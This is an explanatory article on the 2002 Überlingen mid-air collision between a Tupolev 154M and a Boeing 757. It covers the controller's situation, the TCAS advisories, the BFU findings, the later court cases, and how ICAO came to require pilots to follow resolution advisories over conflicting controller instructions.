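Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, could see the Boeing on their radar because it was due to enter their airspace. They also saw an unidentified aircraft crossing its path at the same level. Their own STCA, which was working normally, gave the alarm at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, including with the priority button, and heard an engaged signal at first and later a ringing tone.

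If the Zurich controller had answered a call at 21:33:36, he would have had 80 seconds before TCAS issued its RAs. Technicians restored the main telephone system at 21:34:37, but nobody told him it was working. After 21:34:44 the system recorded three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen, none of which he answered. He was occupied with the two aircraft and then with the Airbus, and BFU thinks he probably ignored the ringing because he believed the telephones were still out of service.

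Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. But the rules did not allow its controllers to intervene in another centre's airspace without first coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. BFU accepted their decision not to broadcast, arguing that a warning would have confused everyone involved and very probably would not have prevented the collision. The investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to the emergency frequency.

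### The last minute

The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the left-hand seat, was a captain under supervision on his second flight to Barcelona. The instructor beside him handled the radio. BFU considered the instructor to be in command, although the airline's documents named the other captain. In the Boeing, the copilot had been flying, but at 21:34:30 he handed control to his captain and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

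The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the Boeing since about 21:33:00, when they noticed its symbol on their TCAS display. The table follows BFU's chronology, but the times of two radio messages come from the FAA reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev 154M | Boeing 757 | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:36 | Pilot flying sees the Boeing, then notes that the display shows no altitude difference | Captain is alone at the controls | Controller is handling the Airbus |
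| 21:34:42 | TA: "traffic, traffic" | TA: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend while the controller is still speaking | | Controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 ft: "expedite, I have crossing traffic" |
| 21:34:56 | RA: "climb, climb". Pilot flying pushes the control column forward | RA: "descend, descend" | Controller's message ends |
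| 21:34:58 | | Captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend | |
| 21:35:00 | | | Audible conflict alert sounds, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | | | Controller repeats the instruction: "expedite descend" |
| 21:35:05 | Pilot flying pushes the column again; descent rate rises above 2000 ft per minute | Copilot, on his way back to his seat: "traffic right there" | |
| 21:35:07 | Instructor acknowledges the instruction | | |
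| 21:35:10 | | RA: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:13 | | | Controller reports traffic at "2 o'clock", at 36,000 ft. The Boeing is at 10 o'clock and already lower |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | Controller is handling the Airbus and does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | RA: "increase climb" | | New radar picture shows the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:27 | Pilot flying pulls the column back | | |
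| 21:35:30 | | Copilot: "descend hard". Captain pushes the column fully forward | |
| 21:35:31 | Pilot flying pulls back abruptly and applies full thrust | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

#### Two instructions in seven seconds

The TCAS units in both aircraft worked as designed. The Boeing's recorded altitude was about 50 ft lower than the Tupolev's, so the units coordinated a descent for the Boeing and a climb for the Tupolev so that neither would have to cross the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter for the investigation and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first RAs accurately.

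The controller knew nothing of this when he began his message to the Tupolev's crew. The message lasted nearly eight seconds, and the RAs came as it ended. The instructor had already told the pilot flying to descend, and the aircraft began descending in the same second that TCAS announced "climb". The crew briefly discussed the contradiction and kept descending.

BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted to the conflict. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 ft while the Tupolev descended. Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would therefore have prevented the collision. Instead, both aircraft began descending from the same altitude within about two seconds of each other, and each lost about 1110 ft in the 36 seconds after the RAs, an average of 1850 ft per minute.

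The strengthened RAs did not separate the aircraft. When the Boeing's crew obeyed "increase descent", the altitude difference shrank. The conditions for reversing the sense of the RAs were not met.

#### What the controller could see

The controller repeated his instruction because the Tupolev's crew had not acknowledged it. He did not say how close the other aircraft was, and the BFU thought "immediately" would have conveyed the urgency better than "expedite".

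The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was at their 2 o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot, who was sitting behind the pilots and had no duties on this flight, answered that it was on the left. BFU suggests that the controller may have reported a mirror image of the situation, and says that the message temporarily unsettled the crew.

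The controller also gave the Boeing's altitude as 36,000 ft when it had already descended to about 35,600 ft. Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 ft low, which was within normal tolerance. The next update, at 21:35:24, showed the descent, but by then he had turned to the other workstation. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and considered the problem solved, and the Airbus was calling again.

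The controller could learn about the RAs only from the Boeing crew's report. TCAS equipment could send RAs to the ground automatically, but nobody had yet activated that function. The Boeing crew reported their RA 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain had been alone at the controls for the first part of that time, and then exchanges between Zurich and the Tupolev kept the frequency busy. In the rush, both Boeing pilots used the call sign of another flight they often flew. The Airbus crew called on their own frequency at the same moment, and the controller did not take in the Boeing's message. Thirteen seconds remained before the collision, and the BFU doubted that he could have formulated an instruction in that time that would reliably have prevented it.

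Neither crew could resolve the conflict by eye. The night was clear above the clouds, and the moon was below the horizon. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights from about 20 km away, but at night and at that height pilots can hardly judge whether distant lights are above or below them. The BFU therefore concluded that the right-of-way rules had no practical significance in this encounter.

#### The collision

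The aircraft collided almost exactly at right angles. The Boeing's tail fin tore through the Tupolev's left wing near the fuselage, and the Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing lost about 80% of its fin, went out of control and crashed in a wood about 7 km away. Wreckage fell over an area of about 350 square kilometres.

When the controller had finished with the Airbus, he turned back and saw that the Tupolev's symbol had gone red, which meant the radar was no longer receiving a signal. He called the crew at 21:36:01, 21:36:23 and 21:37:17 but received no answer.

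### The causes in the official report

BFU published its report in May 2004. German law limits such an investigation to preventing future accidents and excludes any finding of blame or liability. BFU listed two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to lose their separation. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, it was too late to ensure the prescribed distance from the Boeing.
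- The Tupolev's crew followed the instruction to descend and continued to do so after TCAS had advised them to climb.

It also listed systemic causes, meaning the conditions that made those errors possible or more likely:

- The aviation system had not integrated TCAS sufficiently. The rules of ICAO, national authorities, the TCAS manufacturer and the airlines were not standardized, and they were incomplete and partly contradictory.
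- Skyguide's management and quality assurance did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed all open workstations at night.
- They tolerated for years that only one controller worked when traffic was light at night, while the other rested.

The maintenance work and the telephones do not appear in this list, although they take up much of the report. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, Chris Johnson of Glasgow compared the causes with BFU's 19 safety recommendations. He could not link two of the recommendations to any stated cause: better planning and announcement of maintenance, and a backup for a failed telephone system. He also found that BFU said little about how a control centre should assess the risks of maintenance work beforehand.

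The gap matters because the work was planned and many of its effects were foreseeable. Skyguide had adopted a safety policy in October 2001 that required it to assess changes to its systems, but its risk manager did not know about the sector work and so never assessed it. Johnson agreed with BFU that the Swiss principles were sound on paper, but he thought the organisations lacked the experience and staff to apply them and had missed a chance to learn from the two earlier incidents.

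According to FlightGlobal, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management and began using three controllers for the work that one had been doing. Only the Boeing's crew escaped criticism.

### The killing of the controller and the court cases

The controller, Peter Nielsen, gave the investigators four interviews and answered all their questions fully. In early 2004, before their report came out, Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, stabbed Nielsen to death at his home. A Zurich court convicted Kaloyev of intentional killing in October 2005 and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

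Prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. On 4 September 2007, the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them, as Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reported. The court gave three managers suspended 12-month prison sentences and fined the project leader of the maintenance work 13,500 Swiss francs. It acquitted the other four. The Independent reported that they included the controller who had been resting.

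Some of the defendants had blamed Nielsen for not following procedures. The judges found that two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision, and they held the managers responsible for allowing one to work alone. The managers had also known that the maintenance would make Nielsen's work harder. Skyguide, which had admitted partial responsibility, maintained that the collision was caused mainly by the interplay of people, technology and procedures.

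On 27 July 2006 a court in Constance ruled that Germany was liable to Bashkirian Airlines for the loss of its aircraft. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), the court reasoned that securing the airspace was a sovereign task of the German state, which had never effectively transferred it to Switzerland. The letters of agreement under which Zurich controlled the area therefore did not relieve Germany of responsibility. An appeal was still pending in September 2008.

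In a related case that month, Skyguide's insurer argued that the Bashkirian Airlines crew shared the blame because they should have taken evasive action. Expatica (2008) reported that the court in Constance rejected the claim, ruling that any error by the Russian pilot was "completely insignificant" and gave no basis for shared liability. BFU had named the same crew's descent against their RA as an immediate cause of the collision. The two findings are compatible because a cause in an accident investigation need not be a fault in law. Neither finding explains why trained pilots would descend when TCAS was telling them to climb.

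## Why did one crew obey the controller and the other obey TCAS?

The Boeing's captain followed the only instruction he received, but the Tupolev's crew received two that contradicted each other. The documents they had trained with did not make clear which took priority. One passage of their flight manual put the controller's instructions above TCAS, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA.

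### The texts in force

BFU collected the rules and guidance that existed on the night of the collision. ICAO covered airborne collision avoidance systems in Annex 2 (its rules of the air), Annex 10 (its technical standards for communication and surveillance equipment) and PANS-OPS (its procedures for flying aircraft). The manufacturer of both aircraft's TCAS units had written a guide for pilots, and the Tu-154M had its own flight operations manual. Germany had published guidance for its airspace. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an association of European regulators, issued a training leaflet in October 1998, and the FAA issued a circular in October 2001.

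| Text | What pilots were to do | What it supported in the Tupolev's cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 | Take whatever action best averts a collision, including manoeuvres based on RAs | Climbing or descending, as the commander judged best |
| ICAO PANS-OPS | Use RAs as assistance; the commander keeps "full authority" | Climbing or descending, as the commander judged best |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA, above all when both aircraft have TCAS | Climbing or staying level |
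| Manufacturer's guide | Treat TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but follow an RA that conflicts with a clearance | Climbing, although "backup" could suggest descending |
| Tu-154M manual | Treat lookout and the controller's instructions as most important; never manoeuvre contrary to an RA | Descending under the first rule, climbing or staying level under the second |
| German guidance | Follow RAs unless the other aircraft is in sight and no deviation is needed; never manoeuvre the opposite way | Climbing, or at least not descending |
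| JAA leaflet | Follow the RA if it conflicts with a simultaneous instruction from the controller | Climbing |
| FAA circular | Respond at once, unless that would endanger the flight or the crew can ensure separation by sight | Climbing |

The JAA leaflet covered the Tupolev crew's situation exactly, but neither aircraft was legally bound by it because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, belonged to the JAA. The FAA circular was not binding on either aircraft, though the Boeing's operator based its training on it. EUROCONTROL had also published clear advice, but only as recommendations.

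National rules were based on ICAO's procedures, which did not cover a controller ordering the opposite manoeuvre at the same moment as an RA. In PANS-OPS, ICAO told pilots who had departed from a controller's instruction because of an RA to return to it promptly and report what they had done, so it expected pilots to leave a clearance when an RA required it. But it also told commanders that nothing in the procedures limited their authority to choose. BFU thought this freedom was incompatible with how TCAS works. It accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but argued that he has no better basis for it than the RA.

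ICAO's warning against opposite manoeuvres was clear, but it was in an attachment to Annex 10, which consists mainly of technical specifications. BFU thought it belonged in the rules of the air or in PANS-OPS, where pilots would look for it. Following the warning could have prevented the collision even if the Tupolev's crew had not climbed. If the Boeing had kept to the 1500 ft per minute of its first RA, it would have descended about 700 ft by the time the paths crossed, and a Tupolev still near 36,000 ft would have passed well above it.

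Under PANS-ATM, the procedures for controllers, a controller had to stop trying to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot reported an RA. Until then, he had to handle aircraft with TCAS the same way as aircraft without it. Nobody had reported an RA when Nielsen repeated his instruction to descend, seven seconds after the RAs. The Tupolev's crew never reported theirs, as FlightGlobal noted in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

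#### The "backup" and the flight manual

In its guide to TCAS, the manufacturer described the system as a backup to air traffic control and to "see and avoid". The designers meant that TCAS steps in after the main system has failed, but "backup" can also mean a lower-ranking system to be used only when the main one is missing. Elsewhere in the guide, the manufacturer told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an RA that conflicted with a clearance, and to follow it unless they invoked their emergency authority. It also warned that reluctance to leave a clearance would reduce or cancel the protection. The guide existed in Russian and English, and the Russian training centres used it to train the Tupolev's crew.

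The Tu-154M manual tended towards the second meaning. One passage described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when the crew had no contact with the controller. The table of responses to RAs was headed "Recommendation to the crew". But under the title "Attention", the manual flatly prohibited manoeuvring contrary to an advisory. BFU concluded that the crew were not obliged to follow an RA but were obliged not to fly against one.

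Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS a climb, the Tupolev's crew could not comply with both parts of the manual. According to the FAA's training account, investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had been taught. The Tupolev's crew did follow procedure in giving priority to the controller, but their descent broke the manual's prohibition on manoeuvring against TCAS.

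A Russian rule of the air also favoured a descent. When two aircraft converged at the same level, the pilot who saw the other on his left had to descend, and the pilot who saw the other on his right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so under this rule the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing climbed, the reverse of the RAs. However, German rules applied over Überlingen, and BFU does not mention the Russian rule when it discusses why the crew descended. The rule may have made a descent seem natural to pilots who flew mostly in Russia, but there is no direct evidence that they thought of it.

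### What the Tupolev's crew had practised

All of the Tupolev's flight crew except the flight engineer had completed a TCAS course and passed its test between October 2000 and January 2001. The Russian programme included 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practical work, which took place in a Tu-154M on the ground because the airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS.

The Russian authority had based the programme on EUROCONTROL's 1997 guidance but left out simulator and computer-based exercises. EUROCONTROL regarded theory and simulator practice as inseparable. An RA is stressful and allows little time, so crews need to rehearse the right response as well as know it. Computer exercises can also teach pilots how an encounter develops, so that they are ready for an RA.

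The crew had little experience of using TCAS in service to make up for this. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the airline fitted it only to aircraft that flew to regions where it was compulsory. In the first half of 2002, the captain made twelve international flights with TCAS and the instructor made four. According to the airline, neither had ever had a TCAS alert that called for action, so the "climb" over Überlingen was probably their first real RA.

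### The decision in the Tupolev's cockpit

Either of the two men at the controls could have been taken for the commander. The aviation ministry's instructions named the instructor as commander, while the airline's documents named the captain he was supervising. The captain, 52, had 12,070 flying hours. The instructor, 40, had 8,500, but he was the airline's chief pilot.

On an ordinary flight, the captain would have commanded, with the copilot second in rank. With the instructor aboard, the captain was flying without a commander's usual responsibility, and the copilot had no defined place in the crew. The BFU could not determine in detail how this affected the crew. The conflicting documents do not seem to have mattered much at the critical moment, because the instructor made the decision and nobody disputed his authority.

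#### An instruction that came first

The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction had not come seven seconds before the RA. They had noticed the Boeing when it was about 27 NM away and had spent more than a minute trying to work out where it was going. They knew it was at their level, and the TA had prepared them for a manoeuvre. The order to descend because of crossing traffic matched what they could see and ended their uncertainty.

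The captain was already pushing the column forward when the RA came, so following it would have meant reversing a decision the crew had just made. They also appear to have understood the controller's instruction as an urgent order to avoid a collision, not a routine change of level. From their point of view, a controller watching both aircraft on radar and a device on board were giving opposite instructions for avoiding the same collision.

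The copilot raised the contradiction at 21:34:59.

- Copilot: "It says climb."
- Instructor: "He is guiding us down."
- Copilot: "Descend?"

The controller's repeated instruction ended the discussion four seconds after it began. At 21:35:02, just before the controller spoke, the captain had pulled the column back and the descent had stopped steepening. The BFU considered whether this was a late response to the RA or to the copilot's remark, but thought the captain was only steadying the rate of descent. A second later somebody, probably the instructor, reduced the engine thrust further, and the captain then pushed the column forward again. If the captain did hesitate, the controller's second instruction ended the hesitation.

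BFU suggested three possible reasons for the instructor's decision and could not tell which of them applied:

- He had great confidence in air traffic control and saw no cause to question it.
- He doubted that an RA entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know TCAS well enough to realize that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite RA.

The third matters most for the outcome. A pilot who thinks TCAS advises only his own aircraft may see descending as just as good an escape as climbing. He may not realize that the Boeing's crew is probably being told to descend, which is a strong reason not to. The controller made this error easier by reporting the traffic at 36,000 ft, which implied that the Tupolev was already moving away from it. The BFU could understand why the instructor thought his decision was correct.

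#### Signs that the descent was not working

Nobody in the Tupolev reacted when the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent. The BFU thinks the message may have been hard to make out, or the Tupolev's crew may have been too stressed to understand it.

The Tupolev crew's TCAS display also contained a clue that the Boeing was descending. By 21:35:24, the Tupolev had descended about 700 ft. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 ft, the display would have shown it about 700 ft above them, but it was still within 100 ft of their altitude.

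The navigator came close to the right conclusion. In the BFU's transcript of the last minute, he says the Boeing is going below them, and the instructor asks "Why below?" before ordering a descent. The navigator repeats his warning while the controller is giving the wrong position for the Boeing. That error probably kept the instructor searching the wrong part of the sky.

When TCAS strengthened its RA, the copilot again remarked that it was telling them to climb, but nobody took this up. The BFU thought that the copilot probably understood TCAS well but did not press his point firmly enough to make the instructor reconsider. The instructor had made his decision without consulting anyone, which may have discouraged the others from objecting.

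Crew resource management training, which teaches crews to share information and question decisions, addresses this problem. Only the captain and the instructor had received it, and the instructor was also qualified to teach it. None of the crew had practised such situations in simulator exercises that reproduce a full flight.

BFU lists the crew's descent and the contradictory rules as separate causes, but the two are closely connected. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* links both to BFU's recommendation that pilots be required to follow RAs. A clear rule would not have guaranteed a climb, but it would have given the copilot a stronger argument than "It says climb".

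### The Boeing's crew

Both Boeing pilots had taken a TCAS course based on the FAA's training programme, the captain in November 2001 and the copilot in April 2002. Each scored more than 90% in the examination. They then practised responding to RAs in a Boeing 757 simulator in Doha, where they also learned to divide the work between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. The captain last practised these exercises in the simulator on 24 and 25 June 2002, a week before the accident.

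The 757 crew's company manual told them to begin an RA manoeuvre immediately and never to fly opposite to an RA. They could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they did not need to deviate. The documents still did not make compliance strictly compulsory. Boeing's 757 training manual described manoeuvring opposite to an RA only as "not recommended", and the captain kept the final decision. BFU found some room for misinterpretation here too, but considered that the crew had acted correctly.

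The Boeing's captain never had to choose between two instructions, because the controller had said nothing to him since the conflict began. His training had prepared him to leave his clearance to follow an RA. His simulator exercises, like others in the industry at the time, had not included an RA that contradicted a controller's instruction.

The Boeing's captain could hear the controller telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, but his own RA came in the last second of that message. The BFU thinks he concentrated on the RA and probably did not work out what the message meant for him. The copilot was away from his seat and could not hear the radio.

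Training probably explains part of the difference in the crews' behaviour. The Boeing's crew had clearer procedures and recent practice, but the accident does not show what their captain would have done if Nielsen had told him to climb seven seconds before TCAS told him to descend.

### The near-collision in Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had come close to the same accident. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 was climbing after take-off from Tokyo and a DC-10 was cruising towards the city at 37,000 ft. The two aircraft carried 677 people. A trainee controller noticed the conflict and meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but gave the 747's flight number by mistake.

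The 747's captain began to descend as the controller had instructed. TCAS then issued a climb RA to the 747 and a descend RA to the DC-10. The 747's captain kept descending and the DC-10's crew followed their RA, so both aircraft descended on converging paths, as the Tupolev and the Boeing later did over Überlingen. It was daylight, and the 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to push the nose down sharply and pass beneath it. The aircraft missed each other by about 135 m. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747.

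In both events, the controller's instruction came first, the pilot began to follow it, and a contrary RA did not change his mind. The Japanese controller had addressed the wrong aircraft, while Nielsen addressed the one he intended, but neither crew could have judged from the cockpit whether the instruction was sound. The Japanese crew flew for a large airline with long international experience, so the problem was not limited to Russian crews or the Tu-154M manual.

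The warning from Japan had not changed ICAO's procedures by the time the aircraft collided over Überlingen in July 2002. The PANS-OPS text then in force still left the choice to the commander and had no rule for an RA that contradicted a controller. Japan's investigators published their final report later that month. The Tupolev's crew had all finished their TCAS courses by 9 January 2001, three weeks before the near-collision in Japan, so the courses could not have covered it. The page of their manual that called the response to an RA a recommendation was dated 22 March 2001, seven weeks after the near-collision.

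## Who has the last word when a controller and the collision avoidance system disagree?

The collision avoidance system now has the last word, but only on climbing and descending, and only until the crew hears "clear of conflict". A crew that receives a resolution advisory (RA) must follow it at once, even if the controller has just told them to do the opposite. ICAO adopted this rule in 2003, after two crews in 17 months had flown against their RAs because a controller's instruction had come first.

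### What pilots and controllers must do

ICAO's PANS-OPS requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". They must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to the RA.

Europe's common rules of the air, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, include the same duties. Under the British text, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, crews must also tell the controller about any RA that takes them off their clearance, as soon as their workload permits. They must comply promptly if the RA changes and depart from the flight path no more than an RA requires. When the conflict is over, they return to their clearance and tell the controller they are doing so.

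An RA overrides only the vertical part of a controller's instruction. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, quotes the EU's operating rules for airlines, which tell crews to fly in the direction the RA indicates even if this conflicts with "the vertical element" of an instruction. If a controller has ordered a descending turn and TCAS orders a climb, the crew can therefore climb while turning.

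ICAO gives stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over an RA. A crew may also decline an RA that would otherwise endanger the aircraft. Neither ICAO nor the European rule extends this exception to the ban on manoeuvring opposite to an RA, so a crew who cannot safely follow a climb RA may stay level but may not descend. FlightGlobal reported a "safety flash" with similar advice for pilots near their aircraft's maximum altitude, which was to climb at least a little and not descend.

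European crews must normally keep TCAS in the mode that produces RAs. They may switch to TA-only mode only if an abnormal procedure calls for it or the aircraft's performance is limited, for example after an engine failure.

Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that its manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new clearance.

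The controllers' rules of 2002 differed from this in two ways. They required controllers to give traffic information to a crew following an RA, a duty that the present European rule leaves out. Nielsen's message about traffic at 2 o'clock shows how such information can mislead. Under the 2002 rules, the controller's responsibility also ended only when the aircraft left its clearance, whereas now a pilot's report of an RA is enough.

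American law is less strict. The general flight rules (14 CFR 91.123) permit a pilot to deviate from a clearance in response to an RA but do not require it. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 90-120*, which replaced the circular for airlines in November 2024, gives the detailed procedures. The FAA calls it an acceptable means, "but not the only means", of complying with the regulations.

### How ICAO came to adopt the rule

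In August 1997, before the accident, ICAO sent governments training objectives for pilots. One was to follow the RA if a controller gave a conflicting instruction at the same time, because the controller might not know about the RA. However, this was training guidance attached to a letter, and BFU found it partly inconsistent with Annex 2 and PANS-OPS.

On 30 August 2002, two months after the collision, ICAO sent the objectives out again with an urgent letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). The final report on the near-collision in Japan had prompted the letter, while the Überlingen investigation was still under way. ICAO asked governments to make sure that national documents and airline manuals stressed that crews must follow an RA and must never manoeuvre against it, whatever the controller says. It also asked for regular training and for checks in which crews had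 to demonstrate their response.

The BFU also acted before its final report. On 1 October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow RAs, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the RA. The wording on timing mattered because Nielsen's first instruction had come before the RA.

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, which prepares its technical rules, then reviewed the procedures and consulted governments. The governments widely supported the change, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). ICAO's Council approved the new PANS-OPS text for use in 2003. On 13 March 2003 it also amended Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft. From 27 November, airlines' operations manuals had to include instructions and training requirements for avoiding collisions and using ACAS.

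In its final report of May 2004, BFU asked ICAO to make all its texts on this subject uniform and unambiguous. It wanted pilots to neither start nor continue a manoeuvre against an RA. This would have covered the Tupolev's crew, who had begun to descend when the RA came and might have argued that they were only continuing. ICAO had warned in 2003 that failing to manoeuvre could cause a collision if an aircraft was already moving the wrong way.

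The European Commission later moved its rules on RAs from a regulation on collision avoidance equipment to the common rules of the air. It described these rules as safety-critical for both pilots and controllers, especially where the two interact. ICAO still keeps the procedures for pilots and controllers in separate documents. *Appendix 1 to Opinion 03/2024* (2024), draft guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, refers pilots to Volume III of PANS-OPS and controllers to PANS-ATM.

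### Four possible outcomes over Überlingen

The altitudes at Überlingen allow a rough test of the rule. The Boeing's flight recorder gave a mean cruising altitude of 36,005 ft. Twenty-five minutes before the accident, a monitoring station at Linz in Austria had measured the Tupolev at 36,040 ft. The Tupolev's autopilot held that altitude until the crew began to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft.

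Each crew could follow TCAS or the controller. For the Boeing's crew, following the controller meant staying at their cleared level, because Nielsen had given them no new instruction. The table uses the altitude of impact for the descents the crews actually flew. For manoeuvres they did not fly, it uses the standard TCAS response, which changes an aircraft's altitude by about 710 ft in 35 seconds. The gaps in the table are calculated from these altitudes and are not findings of the investigation.

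| Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154M | Boeing's altitude | Tupolev's altitude | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows TCAS, descends | Follows controller, descends | 34,890 ft | 34,890 ft | 0 ft (the collision) |
| Stays at cleared level | Follows controller, descends | 36,005 ft | 34,890 ft | 1115 ft |
| Follows TCAS, descends | Follows TCAS, climbs | 35,295 ft | 36,750 ft | 1455 ft |
| Stays at cleared level | Follows TCAS, climbs | 36,005 ft | 36,750 ft | 745 ft |

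EUROCONTROL's three simulations for the investigation also gave a safe vertical separation when both crews followed their first RAs accurately. BFU doesn't give the distance, but 1455 ft is probably too high, because TCAS would have told the crews to level off once it had secured the 600 ft it seeks at that altitude. By this arithmetic, the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. However, BFU found that Nielsen's instruction came too late to ensure the prescribed separation.

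The table shows that the crews needed a common authority, but not which one it should be. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had done what the controller wanted. They would also have missed if the Tupolev had climbed and the Boeing had ignored its RA, but only because Nielsen had not told the Boeing to move. If he had told it to climb, both aircraft would have climbed and met 35 ft apart.

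The case for giving TCAS priority is clearer if the controller says nothing. Suppose Nielsen had noticed the conflict a minute later than he did. If both crews had given priority to the controller, they would have stayed at their cleared levels, 35 ft apart, and collided. If both had given priority to TCAS, they would have separated whether he noticed or not. A rule that puts the controller first fails when the controller has made a mistake, which is when the crews most need TCAS.

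TCAS also gives both crews compatible instructions at once. Over Überlingen the two units issued opposite RAs in the same second, whereas Nielsen took nearly eight seconds to instruct one crew. Neither choice of direction was unreasonable. Nielsen told the Tupolev to descend, which suited the lower level Zurich had planned for it later on its route. TCAS selected the Boeing to descend because it appeared one or two 25 ft steps lower than the Tupolev.

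BFU gave a more general reason for putting the RA first, arguing that TCAS issues an RA only if other protections, such as separation by a controller, have been insufficient or wrong. In practice, TCAS also issues RAs when a controller's plan is working, for example when one aircraft is about to level off 1000 ft below another. But a crew can't reliably tell such an RA from a necessary one, and checking with the controller would use up the seconds they have for the manoeuvre.

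### Should the pilot decide?

The commander is legally responsible for the aircraft and may know things TCAS does not. TCAS takes no account of storms or terrain and can be misled by a faulty altitude report. The crew may also have the other aircraft in sight. European law still recognises this responsibility. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing in the rules of the air relieves the commander of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

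The near-collision in Japan somewhat supports this view. The 747's captain avoided the DC-10 by pushing the nose down, against his RA to climb. Following the RA at that moment might have been fatal. But he was in that position because he had not followed it earlier, and he could judge the DC-10's path because it was daylight.

Pilots judge other aircraft much less reliably by sight at night, and the Tupolev's crew could not judge the Boeing's height from its lights. ICAO now warns pilots that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the resolution advisory, and that what they see may be misleading. The FAA's 2001 circular allowed an exception for separation by sight, but ICAO's current rule does not.

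Some manuals may still mislead pilots. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had warned in a safety bulletin that some did not explain the procedures adequately, and that crews might read them as permission to disregard an RA based on what they could see.

ICAO's training objectives require pilots to understand that failing to respond to an RA can leave the other crew worse protected than if the pilot's own aircraft had no ACAS. The other aircraft's system limits its options on the assumption that both aircraft will comply.

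Earlier FAA guidance, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, stated that a crew who do not respond to an RA effectively take responsibility for the outcome. This fairly describes accountability, but it would have been little use over Überlingen, because the Tupolev's crew had no way to establish a safe separation by themselves.

Pilots can still use their judgement when they know better than the system, for example when a climb would stall the aircraft. The rule forbids them from manoeuvring opposite to the system's instruction, which only makes sense if they can predict what the other crew will do.

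### Should the controller decide?

A controller sees more of the surrounding traffic than a pilot does. TCAS can track several threats, but it reacts to their current movements. The controller knows where each aircraft is supposed to go and may know that a third aircraft is about to enter the level an RA is sending a crew to. In dense airspace, where aircraft fly 1000 ft above one another, a large response to one conflict can cause another.

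A controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, and the crew then has to hear the instruction and act on it. Zurich's display updated every 12 seconds. The BFU recommended 8 seconds or less for en-route airspace, which is still slower than TCAS's one-second cycle. The "safety flash" that FlightGlobal reported gave this delay as a reason to trust the RA, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

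RAs also usually require an altitude change of less than 300 ft, which leaves room between the aircraft and traffic at the next level. Crews who overreact use up that room, so the rule is to deviate as little as possible. If a third aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS can account for it in a new or combined RA, although this may not give full separation from every aircraft.

The rule still leaves a gap in responsibility. While a crew follows an RA, the controller is not responsible for separating them from the other aircraft affected, and TCAS aims for less separation than a controller would keep. The ban on new instructions applies only to the aircraft whose pilot has reported the RA, so controllers can still instruct the other one. If that aircraft has no TCAS, nothing coordinates the controller's instruction with the RA, and both aircraft may be sent the same way.

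The present rule works best if the controller knows that an RA is in progress. Otherwise, he may unknowingly give an instruction that contradicts it, as Nielsen did when he repeated his order to descend.

### Showing RAs to the controller

RA downlink would let controllers see an RA without a call from the crew. TCAS passes the RA to the aircraft's Mode S transponder, and a suitable ground radar reads it on a later sweep. The controller's display can then show the climb or descend instruction next to the aircraft's symbol. The aircraft can also broadcast the RA, so that ground receivers can pick it up between radar sweeps.

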